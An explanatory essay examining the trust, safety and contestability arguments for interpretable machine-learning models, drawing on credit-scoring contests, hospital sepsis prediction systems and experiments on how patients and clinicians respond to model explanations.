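# Trust, safety and contestability as reasons to make machine-learning models interpretable

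## The three arguments for interpretable models

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, which patients need urgent care and which defendants are likely to reoffend. A model is interpretable to the degree that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces research on interpretability back to at least the early 1990s. Advocates of interpretable models usually give some version of three arguments: people hesitate to trust a system they cannot follow, engineers cannot fix a fault they have not found, and nobody can dispute a decision that comes without reasons.

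Loan applications are a convenient example. For a public contest in 2018, the American credit-scoring company FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications from real homeowners for credit secured on their houses. Each record contains 23 facts from a credit bureau, such as the average age of the person's accounts. It also shows whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a prize-winning entry that predicts this outcome for new applicants.

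### How a model learns from past loans

Each of the 23 facts is a feature, a piece of information about a case that a model takes as input. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, every feature has a weight. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training means setting the weights. A program repeatedly compares the model's probabilities with what past borrowers did, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program isn't given a rule that missed payments are a bad sign. It learns that association from the records, along with any other that lowers the error.

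Larger models have more steps between the features and the answer. A neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers, and training also sets the weights that produce them. An internal representation is a pattern among these numbers that stands for something, such as a person's gender. Since no one chose these patterns, no one can simply look up what they mean. This is less of a problem for loans than for photographs or text. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) points out that each of the 23 credit features already means something to a person, so the algorithm doesn't need to construct its own representation.

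### Why a good test score can hide a fault

Developers judge a model on cases they kept out of training. The contest team split its data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random ranking would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The contest model scored about 0.80.

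The 0.80 figure holds for people like those in the data. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that developers typically split one pool of cases at random into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other. The cases in actual use may differ from both, which is called distribution shift. The shift would be severe if a bank applied the contest model to ordinary customers. Someone had already screened the applicants in the data as being at risk, by a rule that did not come with the data, and roughly half of them defaulted. The bank could not count on 0.80 for its ordinary customers.

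Using a model can itself cause a shift in the data. Lipton's example is an applicant who keeps asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. This improves the applicant's debt ratio and credit score without changing their ability to repay.

A score may also measure something other than what the lender needs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on large collections of other tables, had the highest average AUC, at 0.764. The best conventional method, which combines many small decision trees, reached 0.750. But TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while the average error of plain logistic regression was 0.08 points. AUC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order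 in which a model ranks borrowers. The researchers found the error by comparing predicted with actual default rates, without having to look inside any model. A better test can therefore sometimes correct a misleading one without the need for an interpretable model.

### The arguments and where they come from

Owen Shen, then a computer science student at the University of California, San Diego, set out the three reasons in *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

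Shen writes that people may be reluctant to trust a model with a critical task such as medical diagnosis unless they know how it works, and that transparency could calm some of the fear. A revised version, *Interpretability in Machine Learning* in The Gradient, adds that this fear can slow adoption.

The safety argument starts from distribution shift between training and use, which Shen thinks almost always occurs. Methods that show which features matter to a model, or what its internal representations stand for, could help people catch the resulting failures earlier and give them more chances to intervene.

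Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reviewed or reversed. Shen argues that opaque models don't allow this because they "don't decompose into anything that can be contested". Shen also mentions the criticism of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

Shen credits many of the post's ideas to Lipton, whose own list has five entries:

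- trust;
- causality, the hope that a model's associations will suggest causes for scientists to test;
- transferability, meaning good performance in conditions unlike those of training;
- informativeness, where the model gives a human decision-maker something useful beyond its answer, such as similar past cases;
- fair and ethical decision-making.

Shen's safety argument is closest to transferability. Lipton discusses contestability in only a few lines, under fairness, noting that new European rules called for contestable decisions. Lipton suggests that an explanation would serve that purpose only if it gave clear reasoning that could turn out to be false, and if there were some way to dispute false reasoning and change the decision. Lipton also remarks that little published work on interpretability dealt with contestability, and Shen did not find much more. Other lists are longer, such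 as the nine purposes in Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, which was written for a programme on the safety of autonomous systems. They include accident investigation and informed consent.

According to Lipton, people in all these cases ask to understand a model when they want something from it that its test score does not measure. An employer wants a hiring model to pick productive staff and also to be ethical and lawful, but only productivity is easy to quantify. This explains the demand for interpretability, but it also implies that the demand should shrink whenever someone finds a way to measure the missing quality directly. Lipton accepts this in the case of trust. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it without being interpretable.

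### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. According to Rudin, a model can be opaque because it is proprietary or because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. A model that is neither can still be opaque to readers who lack the training to understand it.

A credit model can be interpretable to the company that built it but not to the people it scores. According to Lipton, FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. The company's analysts can therefore read the weights, but the exact calculation is a trade secret, so applicants can learn only that the score draws on five broad categories, such as payment history and amounts owed. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, but it would do little for the newer credit models that *Interpretable hybrid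 credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes, which combine hundreds of decision trees and leave the lender with no table of coefficients to give a regulator. Even a short published formula may be hard to understand for an applicant who has never seen a logistic regression. Ward similarly argues that a transparent model can serve as its own explanation for engineers but would not suit a non-technical audience.

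### Understandable by design, or explained afterwards

Developers who want to overcome complexity can build a model that people can follow from the start. The contest entry is one of these. Its designers sorted the 23 features into ten groups, which they called subscales; one group, for instance, holds three features about the length of a person's credit history. Within a group, each feature adds risk points in steps, so that an average account age of 48 months or less adds a fixed amount. Group *k* then yields its own probability of default,

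*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)),

where *x*ⱼ is the value of a feature in the group, *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the number of points it adds, *b*ₖ is a constant, and σ is the function that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The final probability combines the groups in the same manner:

*p* = σ(*b* + Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ), with every weight *w*ₖ at least zero.

The restriction on the weights ensures that a higher risk in one group never lowers the total. For one sample applicant, the largest contributions were 1.973 points for late payments and 1.947 for length of credit history. Describing the decision in terms of these points gives a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what led the model to its output, because the model calculates its output from them.

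The alternative is to leave the model opaque and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. LIME, a popular method of this type, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case. For images, a saliency map marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output. Lipton sees an advantage in this approach because developers keep the opaque model's full accuracy, and notes that people explain themselves in much the same way. For example, the reasons a loan officer gives may have little to do with how the decision was made.

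Rudin objects that explanations of a black-box model "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and no one would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. This objection is persuasive against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against a narrower claim, such as that this applicant would have got the loan with an income £3,000 higher, because anyone with access to the model can check that by rerunning it with the higher income.

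Incomplete explanations may be the more common problem. The report on the contest entry cites, as apparently contradictory, credit-score notices that list a customer's low credit use as a strength and having too few accounts as a weakness. Both could be true, but the customer cannot tell how much each factor counts relative to the other.

Models designed to be understood also have limits. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because nobody can understand one that is large enough. Weights can also mislead. For example, vaccination may have a positive or negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Some models fall between the two approaches. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents one that breaks each prediction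 into contributions from the features, but the breakdown does not show how the model computed the coefficients for that case.

Researchers disagree about whether understandable models are less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data whose features already mean something, and the contest entry did as well as the neural networks and tree ensembles its designers tried. The evidence from 2026 is less favourable. In one experiment by Baesens and colleagues, on six large datasets with a default rate of 15%, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.783 and logistic regression 0.716. Some of that gap may come from data preparation, since Baesens and colleagues used default settings, whereas the contest team found that every method improved once they had cut the features into steps. The loss of accuracy is clearer with images. Shen trained a small decision tree to recognise handwritten digits from properties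 a person can name, such as width and brightness, and it got 33% right. A tree of the same depth that used raw pixels got 50%, but its splits made no sense to a reader.

### What would have to be true

Each of the three arguments is a chain of premises, and a chain can fail at any link.

| Argument | Premise | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | People hold back from opaque models | Patients and hospitals deciding whether to rely on them |
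| Trust | Understanding removes the reluctance | Patients and hospitals; doctors who receive explanations |
| Trust | The reliance that follows is justified | Doctors who receive explanations with a model's predictions |
| Safety | Ordinary testing misses some faults | A pneumonia model; chest X-ray models |
| Safety | Inspection reveals them | The pneumonia and X-ray models; language models |
| Safety | Developers can then repair them | The pneumonia model; language models with unwanted representations |
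| Contestability | People should be able to challenge decisions | A refused phone contract under EU law |
| Contestability | A challenge needs reasons | A sentencing score, teacher ratings and Australian welfare debts |
| Contestability | Interpretability supplies true reasons | A refused loan; written reasons from language models |

The first two premises about trust concern behaviour, and a good sales campaign could satisfy both. The third is more demanding because it requires appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A more readable model might just make people more compliant. *Trust in AI* (2022) cites experiments in which people trusted transparent models too much and corrected fewer of the models' mistakes. Sometimes people need to trust each other rather than the model. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong,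 Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, who valued interpretability as much for building confidence between colleagues as for building it in the model.

The safety argument assumes that testing cannot cover every situation a model will face, which seems right in general. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it as nearly impossible to test a model in the full setting where people will use it. But in any given case, a better-chosen test might have found the same problem as inspection. Inspection was plainly not needed to find TabPFN-3's low default predictions. Finding a problem also does not ensure that it can be fixed. A lender who deletes an objectionable feature may find that the remaining ones carry the same information.

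The first premise about contestability is a moral and legal claim, so evidence can show only how far the law accepts it and what happens to people where no challenge is possible. The second is easier to doubt than it looks. An applicant might overturn a refusal by proving that the bank had someone else's payment history on file, without learning anything about the model. As for the third, 

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) describes a growing recognition among scholars that explanations often serve as a basis for challenging decisions but are poorly suited to that purpose. The true reason for a bank's decision helps the applicant only if someone at the bank has the authority to act on it.

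## Patients and hospitals deciding whether to rely on an opaque model

The first two premises of the argument from trust are that people are reluctant to rely on opaque models and that understanding a model removes this reluctance. Medicine offers evidence on both. Researchers have asked patients to choose between a doctor and an algorithm, and hospitals have had to decide whether to use an opaque model to raise alarms about patients.

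### Choosing between a doctor and an algorithm

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five pre-registered experiments with 2,699 participants, filing their plans before collecting data. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines a skin scan for cancer. They thought they understood the doctor better. After they tried to write down the steps involved, their ratings fell, and fell further for the doctor, which showed that they had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more than their understanding of the algorithm.

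In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found that people overestimate how well they understand the decisions of judges, recruiters and radiologists, and do so more than for algorithms making the same decisions. In the radiology experiment, which had about 400 participants, those who simply gave a rating scored their understanding of a radiologist at 4.69 out of 7 and of an algorithm at 3.17. Those who first had to explain how the diagnosis works gave ratings of 2.94 and 2.61, which nearly closed the gap. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does much the same. In a later experiment, some participants first listed ways they differed from a radiologist, and this reduced their overestimate of how well they understood the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. Listing their differences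 from an algorithm had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood the algorithm.

Cadario and colleagues also tested whether a short explanation would make people more willing to use the algorithm. One explanation was a diagram showing that the algorithm compares the user's photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, then gives a result of "low risk" or "high risk". In one experiment, an explanation raised willingness to use the algorithm from 4.61 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale, level with willingness to use the doctor. In another, it rose from 4.66 to 5.49, still below the 6.07 for the doctor. The team then advertised a real skin cancer app on Google. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it does so by comparing their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Over 14,013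 showings, the click rate was 3.29% for the first version and 6.36% for the second.

These results support the claim that a feeling of understanding reduces reluctance. They are weaker support for interpretability itself, because the explanation left the algorithm as opaque as before. Nobody could have used the diagram to check the result for a particular mole, and the maker of a bad app could print the same diagram. Clicking on an advertisement is also very different from acting on a diagnosis.

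One study suggests that patients' actual knowledge of a system has little to do with whether they choose to rely on it. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, asked 200 patients at a public hospital in western China whether they wanted pharmacists or robots to prepare their intravenous infusions. The patients were told that both performed equally well and that neither would cost them anything, and 93.5% chose the pharmacists. In a follow-up experiment online, 130 people rated their understanding of the pharmacists' work at 5.24 out of 7 and of the robots' work at 4.41. But on three factual questions about the process, they averaged 1.14 correct answers for pharmacists and 0.95 for robots, which was not a significant difference. Each question had three options, so guessing would have earned about one point. However, a robot that fills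 syringes is simpler than a diagnostic model, and people may dislike it for different reasons.

Evidence of accuracy can also make people more willing to rely on an opaque model. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 American adults to imagine that they might have leukaemia or a sleep disorder. Participants chose between a specialist and a clinic where a proprietary AI system would make the diagnosis. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the doctor and 47.1% the AI clinic. The researchers randomly varied eight details of the scenario. When the family doctor said that studies had proven the system more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.48, which would turn an even split into roughly 60 to 40. The odds rose by a factor of 1.25 when the family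 doctor recommended the system, and by 1.27 when patients were promised that a trained counsellor would listen to them. Whether the disease was potentially fatal made no significant difference.

None of the eight details explained how the system reaches a diagnosis. The closest was the family doctor's promise to talk the results through with the patient, which had no significant effect. The experiment therefore can't show whether explaining the model would have worked better or worse than proving its accuracy, though it does show that some people will accept an opaque system for other reasons. But most of the 24 patients Robertson and colleagues interviewed beforehand preferred to see only an oncologist, even after hearing that the AI laboratory was more accurate.

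### Health questions put to chatbots

Robertson and colleagues ran their survey in early 2021, before the public had access to chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots are neural networks with too many weights for anyone to read, and their users cannot inspect them. Even so, a growing number of people ask them health questions. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey described by PBS, about two in ten American adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found in February and March 2026 that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, which draws on a June 2026 survey, puts the share who ever do so at 34% and reports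 that a quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

Given these numbers, opacity does not seem to keep people away from AI in medicine, but most users are not leaving the decision to the chatbot. Of the people in KFF's first poll who had asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 80% of all adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year. Robertson and colleagues, by contrast, made people choose between AI and a doctor. Their participants, like the patients in China, would also have paid the same either way, whereas a chatbot is often free and answers at once. Among people who had used AI for health, 65% gave speed as a major reason, 19% the cost of seeing a provider, and only 18% a belief that the information was as reliable as a provider's.

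Patients' reluctance to let an algorithm replace a clinician seems real but narrower than advocates of interpretability tend to assume. Patients resist the replacement when a clinician is just as easy to see, but many will accept the algorithm if it is more convenient.

A KFF poll found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it, and a single poll cannot separate these explanations. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions in plain English may also give people the same feeling of understanding that Cadario and colleagues produced with a diagram.

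*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI plays a part in their care. This is a more modest demand than an explanation of the model, and a clinic could meet it in one sentence without knowing how the model works.

### Two sepsis warning systems

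Unlike a patient, a hospital can test a model before relying on it. One of the main uses for such models has been detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, because early treatment saves lives and the early signs are easy to miss.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a model trained on 42,000 hospital stays that estimates the chance of sepsis within the next four hours from test results, vital signs, medication and medical history. It is a recurrent neural network, an opaque model that takes in measurements as a sequence over time. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hospital's clinical leaders gave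 interpretability a low priority and preferred to have fewer false alarms. Sepsis has many causes, and the treatment is largely the same whatever the cause, so knowing why the model had flagged a patient would not have changed much.

The team built confidence in other ways. For three months before the launch, the model ran silently on live data, which let the team correct mismatches in the records. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alarm threshold. The nurses and doctors who had helped design the system from the start, rather than the statisticians, recommended it to their colleagues. In the last four weeks, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week on relations between the nurses who would receive the alerts and the emergency doctors they would have to phone. Hospital managers wanted statistics, but front-line staff found individual patients' cases more convincing.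 The team called Sepsis Watch a tool and never used the words "artificial intelligence". A patient went on the treatment list only after the attending physician had independently reviewed the case.

All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, including building the system but not counting students and trainees. Nurses used Sepsis Watch continuously throughout the pilot, and two more Duke hospitals adopted it in 2019, but *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), by Sendak and colleagues, gives no figures on whether patients did better. They are also describing their own project, and they acknowledge that Duke Health paid for its development and validation. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, tested the model at four sites of another health system. The team included several of the developers. The AUCs were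 0.906 to 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that false alarms lower more when a condition is rare, was only 0.177 to 0.252.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, released a ready-made sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals installed. The model was a logistic regression, and Epic, like FICO, kept the formula secret. Researchers at Michigan Medicine later tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they measured an area under the curve of 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet.

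Epic and the Michigan Medicine researchers reported different accuracy for Epic's sepsis model partly because they disagreed about what to count. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers the billing codes it used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, because an alarm then adds no new information. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. In the early outside tests cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC ranged from 0.83 down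 to 0.47, which is worse than chance.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, setting each alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
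| Type of model | Logistic regression with the same weights everywhere | Many small decision trees, tuned on each hospital's own records |
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Users in August 2025 | More than 100 organisations | 95 organisations with 731 hospitals |

The new version did better at every site, but it is harder to interpret than the earlier one. It still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that its performance also depends on how sepsis is defined.

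It might have helped somewhat if Epic had published the first formula. Wong and colleagues suspect that one of its faults was the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that counts them will give high scores partly to patients whom a doctor has already noticed. A hospital that could see the weights might have become suspicious before installing the model. But Duke's team deliberately included antibiotics in Sepsis Watch, because earlier work had shown that information about treatment improved the predictions. Someone who read the two lists of inputs could not have known which model to prefer without also evaluating the predictions made before doctors acted.

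The comparison is not controlled. The two systems were used with different patients and different definitions of sepsis, and Duke had a large research staff that most hospitals lack. Even so, the staff at Duke came to rely on a model they could not interpret, and the simplest of the three models was the least reliable.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Several philosophers think Duke's approach is right in principle. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood, but doctors had good evidence that both drugs worked. London adds that medical theories have often been wrong, so a careful trial is a better reason to use a treatment than a plausible explanation of why it works. By the same reasoning, a hospital should prefer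 an accurate model it cannot explain to a less accurate one it can explain.

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a related position they call computational reliabilism. On their view, a person is justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, checks that small changes in conditions don't upset the results, expert judgement, and a history of successful use. They also point to a problem with demanding transparency. If doctors use a second program to explain the first, they need a reason to trust the second, and eventually that reason has to be a record of reliability.

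*Trust in AI* turns the idea into a formula. Trust is always trust to do something in particular, and the trustworthiness of a model *f* is the probability that it will succeed at that, given the available evidence:

P( *S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B* ).

Here *D* stands for the kinds of cases the model will be used on, *T* for the tasks people need it to perform on them, and *B* for everything known about its behaviour. The function *S* equals 1 if the model does well enough and 0 if it fails. For a hospital considering Epic's first model, *D* was its own patients and *T* was to flag sepsis before the staff had noticed it. The evidence in *B* was a fact sheet from tests that used a different definition of sepsis. People can add to *B* by inspecting a model or by running it on more cases. *Trust in AI* therefore holds that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for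 trust, and that interpretability is neither. Duke could do this during its silent period, but patients can't run the model themselves and have to rely on what the hospital tells them.

A model's good record at one hospital may not carry over to another, which is a difficulty for the reliability argument. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100. A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could have missed many patients or overwhelmed its nurses with alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own tests, but note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

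*Trust in AI* also concedes that interpretability has an advantage when people cannot fully specify what they want from a model, and that it may require less data. A hospital that sees few patients with a rare condition could wait years for enough cases to judge a model's record on them, whereas an expert reading an interpretable model might immediately object to how it handles those cases.

Even when a model has been accurate over thousands of patients, the doctor still has to judge whether it is right about this one. Sepsis Watch dealt with that by having a physician examine every flagged patient. Other hospitals might hope that an explanation would help the doctor decide, but they would need separate experiments to show that explanations improve medical decisions. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a model's reliability doesn't settle what the doctor should do. They distinguish between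 believing a prediction and acting on it, and a doctor who has every reason to believe that a treatment would prolong a patient's life still has to ask whether the patient wants it.

### Whether the demand is a double standard

In 2019, John Zerilli and three colleagues raised a different objection to the demand for interpretability. People do not ask doctors to explain the activity in their brains. They accept ordinary reasons, such as "the fever and the low blood pressure worried me", even though these may not faithfully describe how the doctor reached the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think the public overestimates how transparent humans are and so asks too much of machines. In their view, a machine that can give everyday reasons of this kind meets the standard people apply to each other.

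Besides their experiments on felt understanding, Bonezzi and colleagues report three in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. One possible explanation is that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. If people ask more of an algorithm only because they wrongly think they understand how a radiologist reaches a decision, that demand is poorly founded.

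There may be better reasons for it, however. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have defended a higher standard for algorithms in some situations, and the reach of the sepsis models may be a practical reason for one. A doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's own patients, but a fault in Epic's first model could affect patients at hundreds of hospitals at once, so it makes sense to examine the model more closely. Doctors also come with safeguards that a model lacks: they have passed examinations, colleagues can question them on the spot, and they can lose their licences. And the habit of projecting one's own thinking on to other people, which produces the illusion, isn't always misleading. A radiologist resembles the patient more than an algorithm does, and so is less likely to fail in a way that no human would expect.

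These replies justify treating machines differently, but machines can be scrutinized more closely without being interpretable. The worry about scale is at least as good a reason for independent testing as for interpretability, and an accountable physician can supervise an opaque model, as happened at Duke.

Consistency could also mean asking more of doctors. Wong and colleagues did something like this when they compared the second Epic model with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. For patients the model flagged correctly, its alarm came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the health system, but at the chosen threshold it missed four cases in ten. A hospital can weigh the earlier alarms against the missed cases without an explanation from the model or the doctors.

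## Doctors given explanations with a model's predictions

American regulators have encouraged the hope that explanations will help doctors judge when to disbelieve a model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance calls for developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The third premise of the trust argument holds only if reviewing that logic leads clinicians to rely on the models appropriately.

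### An experiment with a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and colleagues published a test of this in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The first two cases came without AI, to measure how well clinicians did alone. Six came with a model's ratings for the three diseases, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

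Some of the ratings came from a sound model and others from models the team had built to fail in a predictable way. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. The team had trained it to estimate age from the X-ray and presented its output as a pneumonia rating.

About half the clinicians also saw a saliency map laid over the X-ray. The sound model's map could highlight medically relevant areas of the lung, while the biased model's map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The accuracy figures below combine the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73% with the changes reported in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

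| | Prediction only | Prediction and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The maps gave clinicians almost no protection against the biased model. Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant. A clinician who ignored the model would have stayed at 73%. Most of the decline came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

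The maps correctly showed that the model was using the wrong parts of the image, so their faithfulness was not the problem. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them. The clinicians may not have known what to conclude from a coloured patch over a patient's bones. They were also answering a web survey and were younger on average than the profession as a whole, so their behaviour on a ward might differ, but a real fault would often be harder to spot than this one.

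### Following a model too much or too little

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting a model's wrong answer and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a right one. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia and is right about 80 of them. A doctor sees its answers and makes the final decision. Since there are only two possible answers, a doctor who overrules a wrong one is right.

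| | Doctor follows the model | Doctor overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 70 correct decisions | 10 errors from underreliance |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 8 errors from overreliance | 12 correct decisions |

This doctor makes 82 correct decisions, two more than the model would alone. Now suppose a persuasive explanation makes the doctor more willing to agree with the model. The doctor then follows it in 74 of the 80 cases where it is right and 17 of the 20 where it is wrong. The doctor agrees with the model 91 times instead of 78, and would probably report trusting it more. But the number of correct decisions falls to 77, because the doctor makes four fewer errors of underreliance and nine more of overreliance.

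More generally, if a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person follows it at a rate *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, the person's accuracy is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

An explanation that makes doctors more likely to follow both correct and incorrect predictions is worthwhile only if the benefit of following more correct ones outweighs the harm of following more incorrect ones. The more accurate the model, the less harm doctors do by agreeing with it blindly.

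In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on a model appropriately. How often people agree with the model doesn't show this either, since a doctor may have reached the same answer independently. Most of the experiments therefore recorded people's answers before and after the model's advice. Researchers could then measure how often people switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the model was wrong.

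In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations resembling those of human experts increased clinicians' trust in the system and in their own diagnoses, but did not make the diagnoses more accurate. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

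Some studies with better results could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, showed clinicians only correct advice. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians improved from 57% to 65% accuracy in predicting whether lung cancer treatment would control the disease. But they received the predictions and explanations together, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

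### Showing people the whole formula

A saliency map shows little about how a model turns the features it detects into an answer. People might catch more mistakes if they could see the entire calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four pre-registered experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. All participants saw the same flats, and the two models' rounded predictions were almost always identical.

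People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's figure.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, using prices typical of the whole country, produced the same result.

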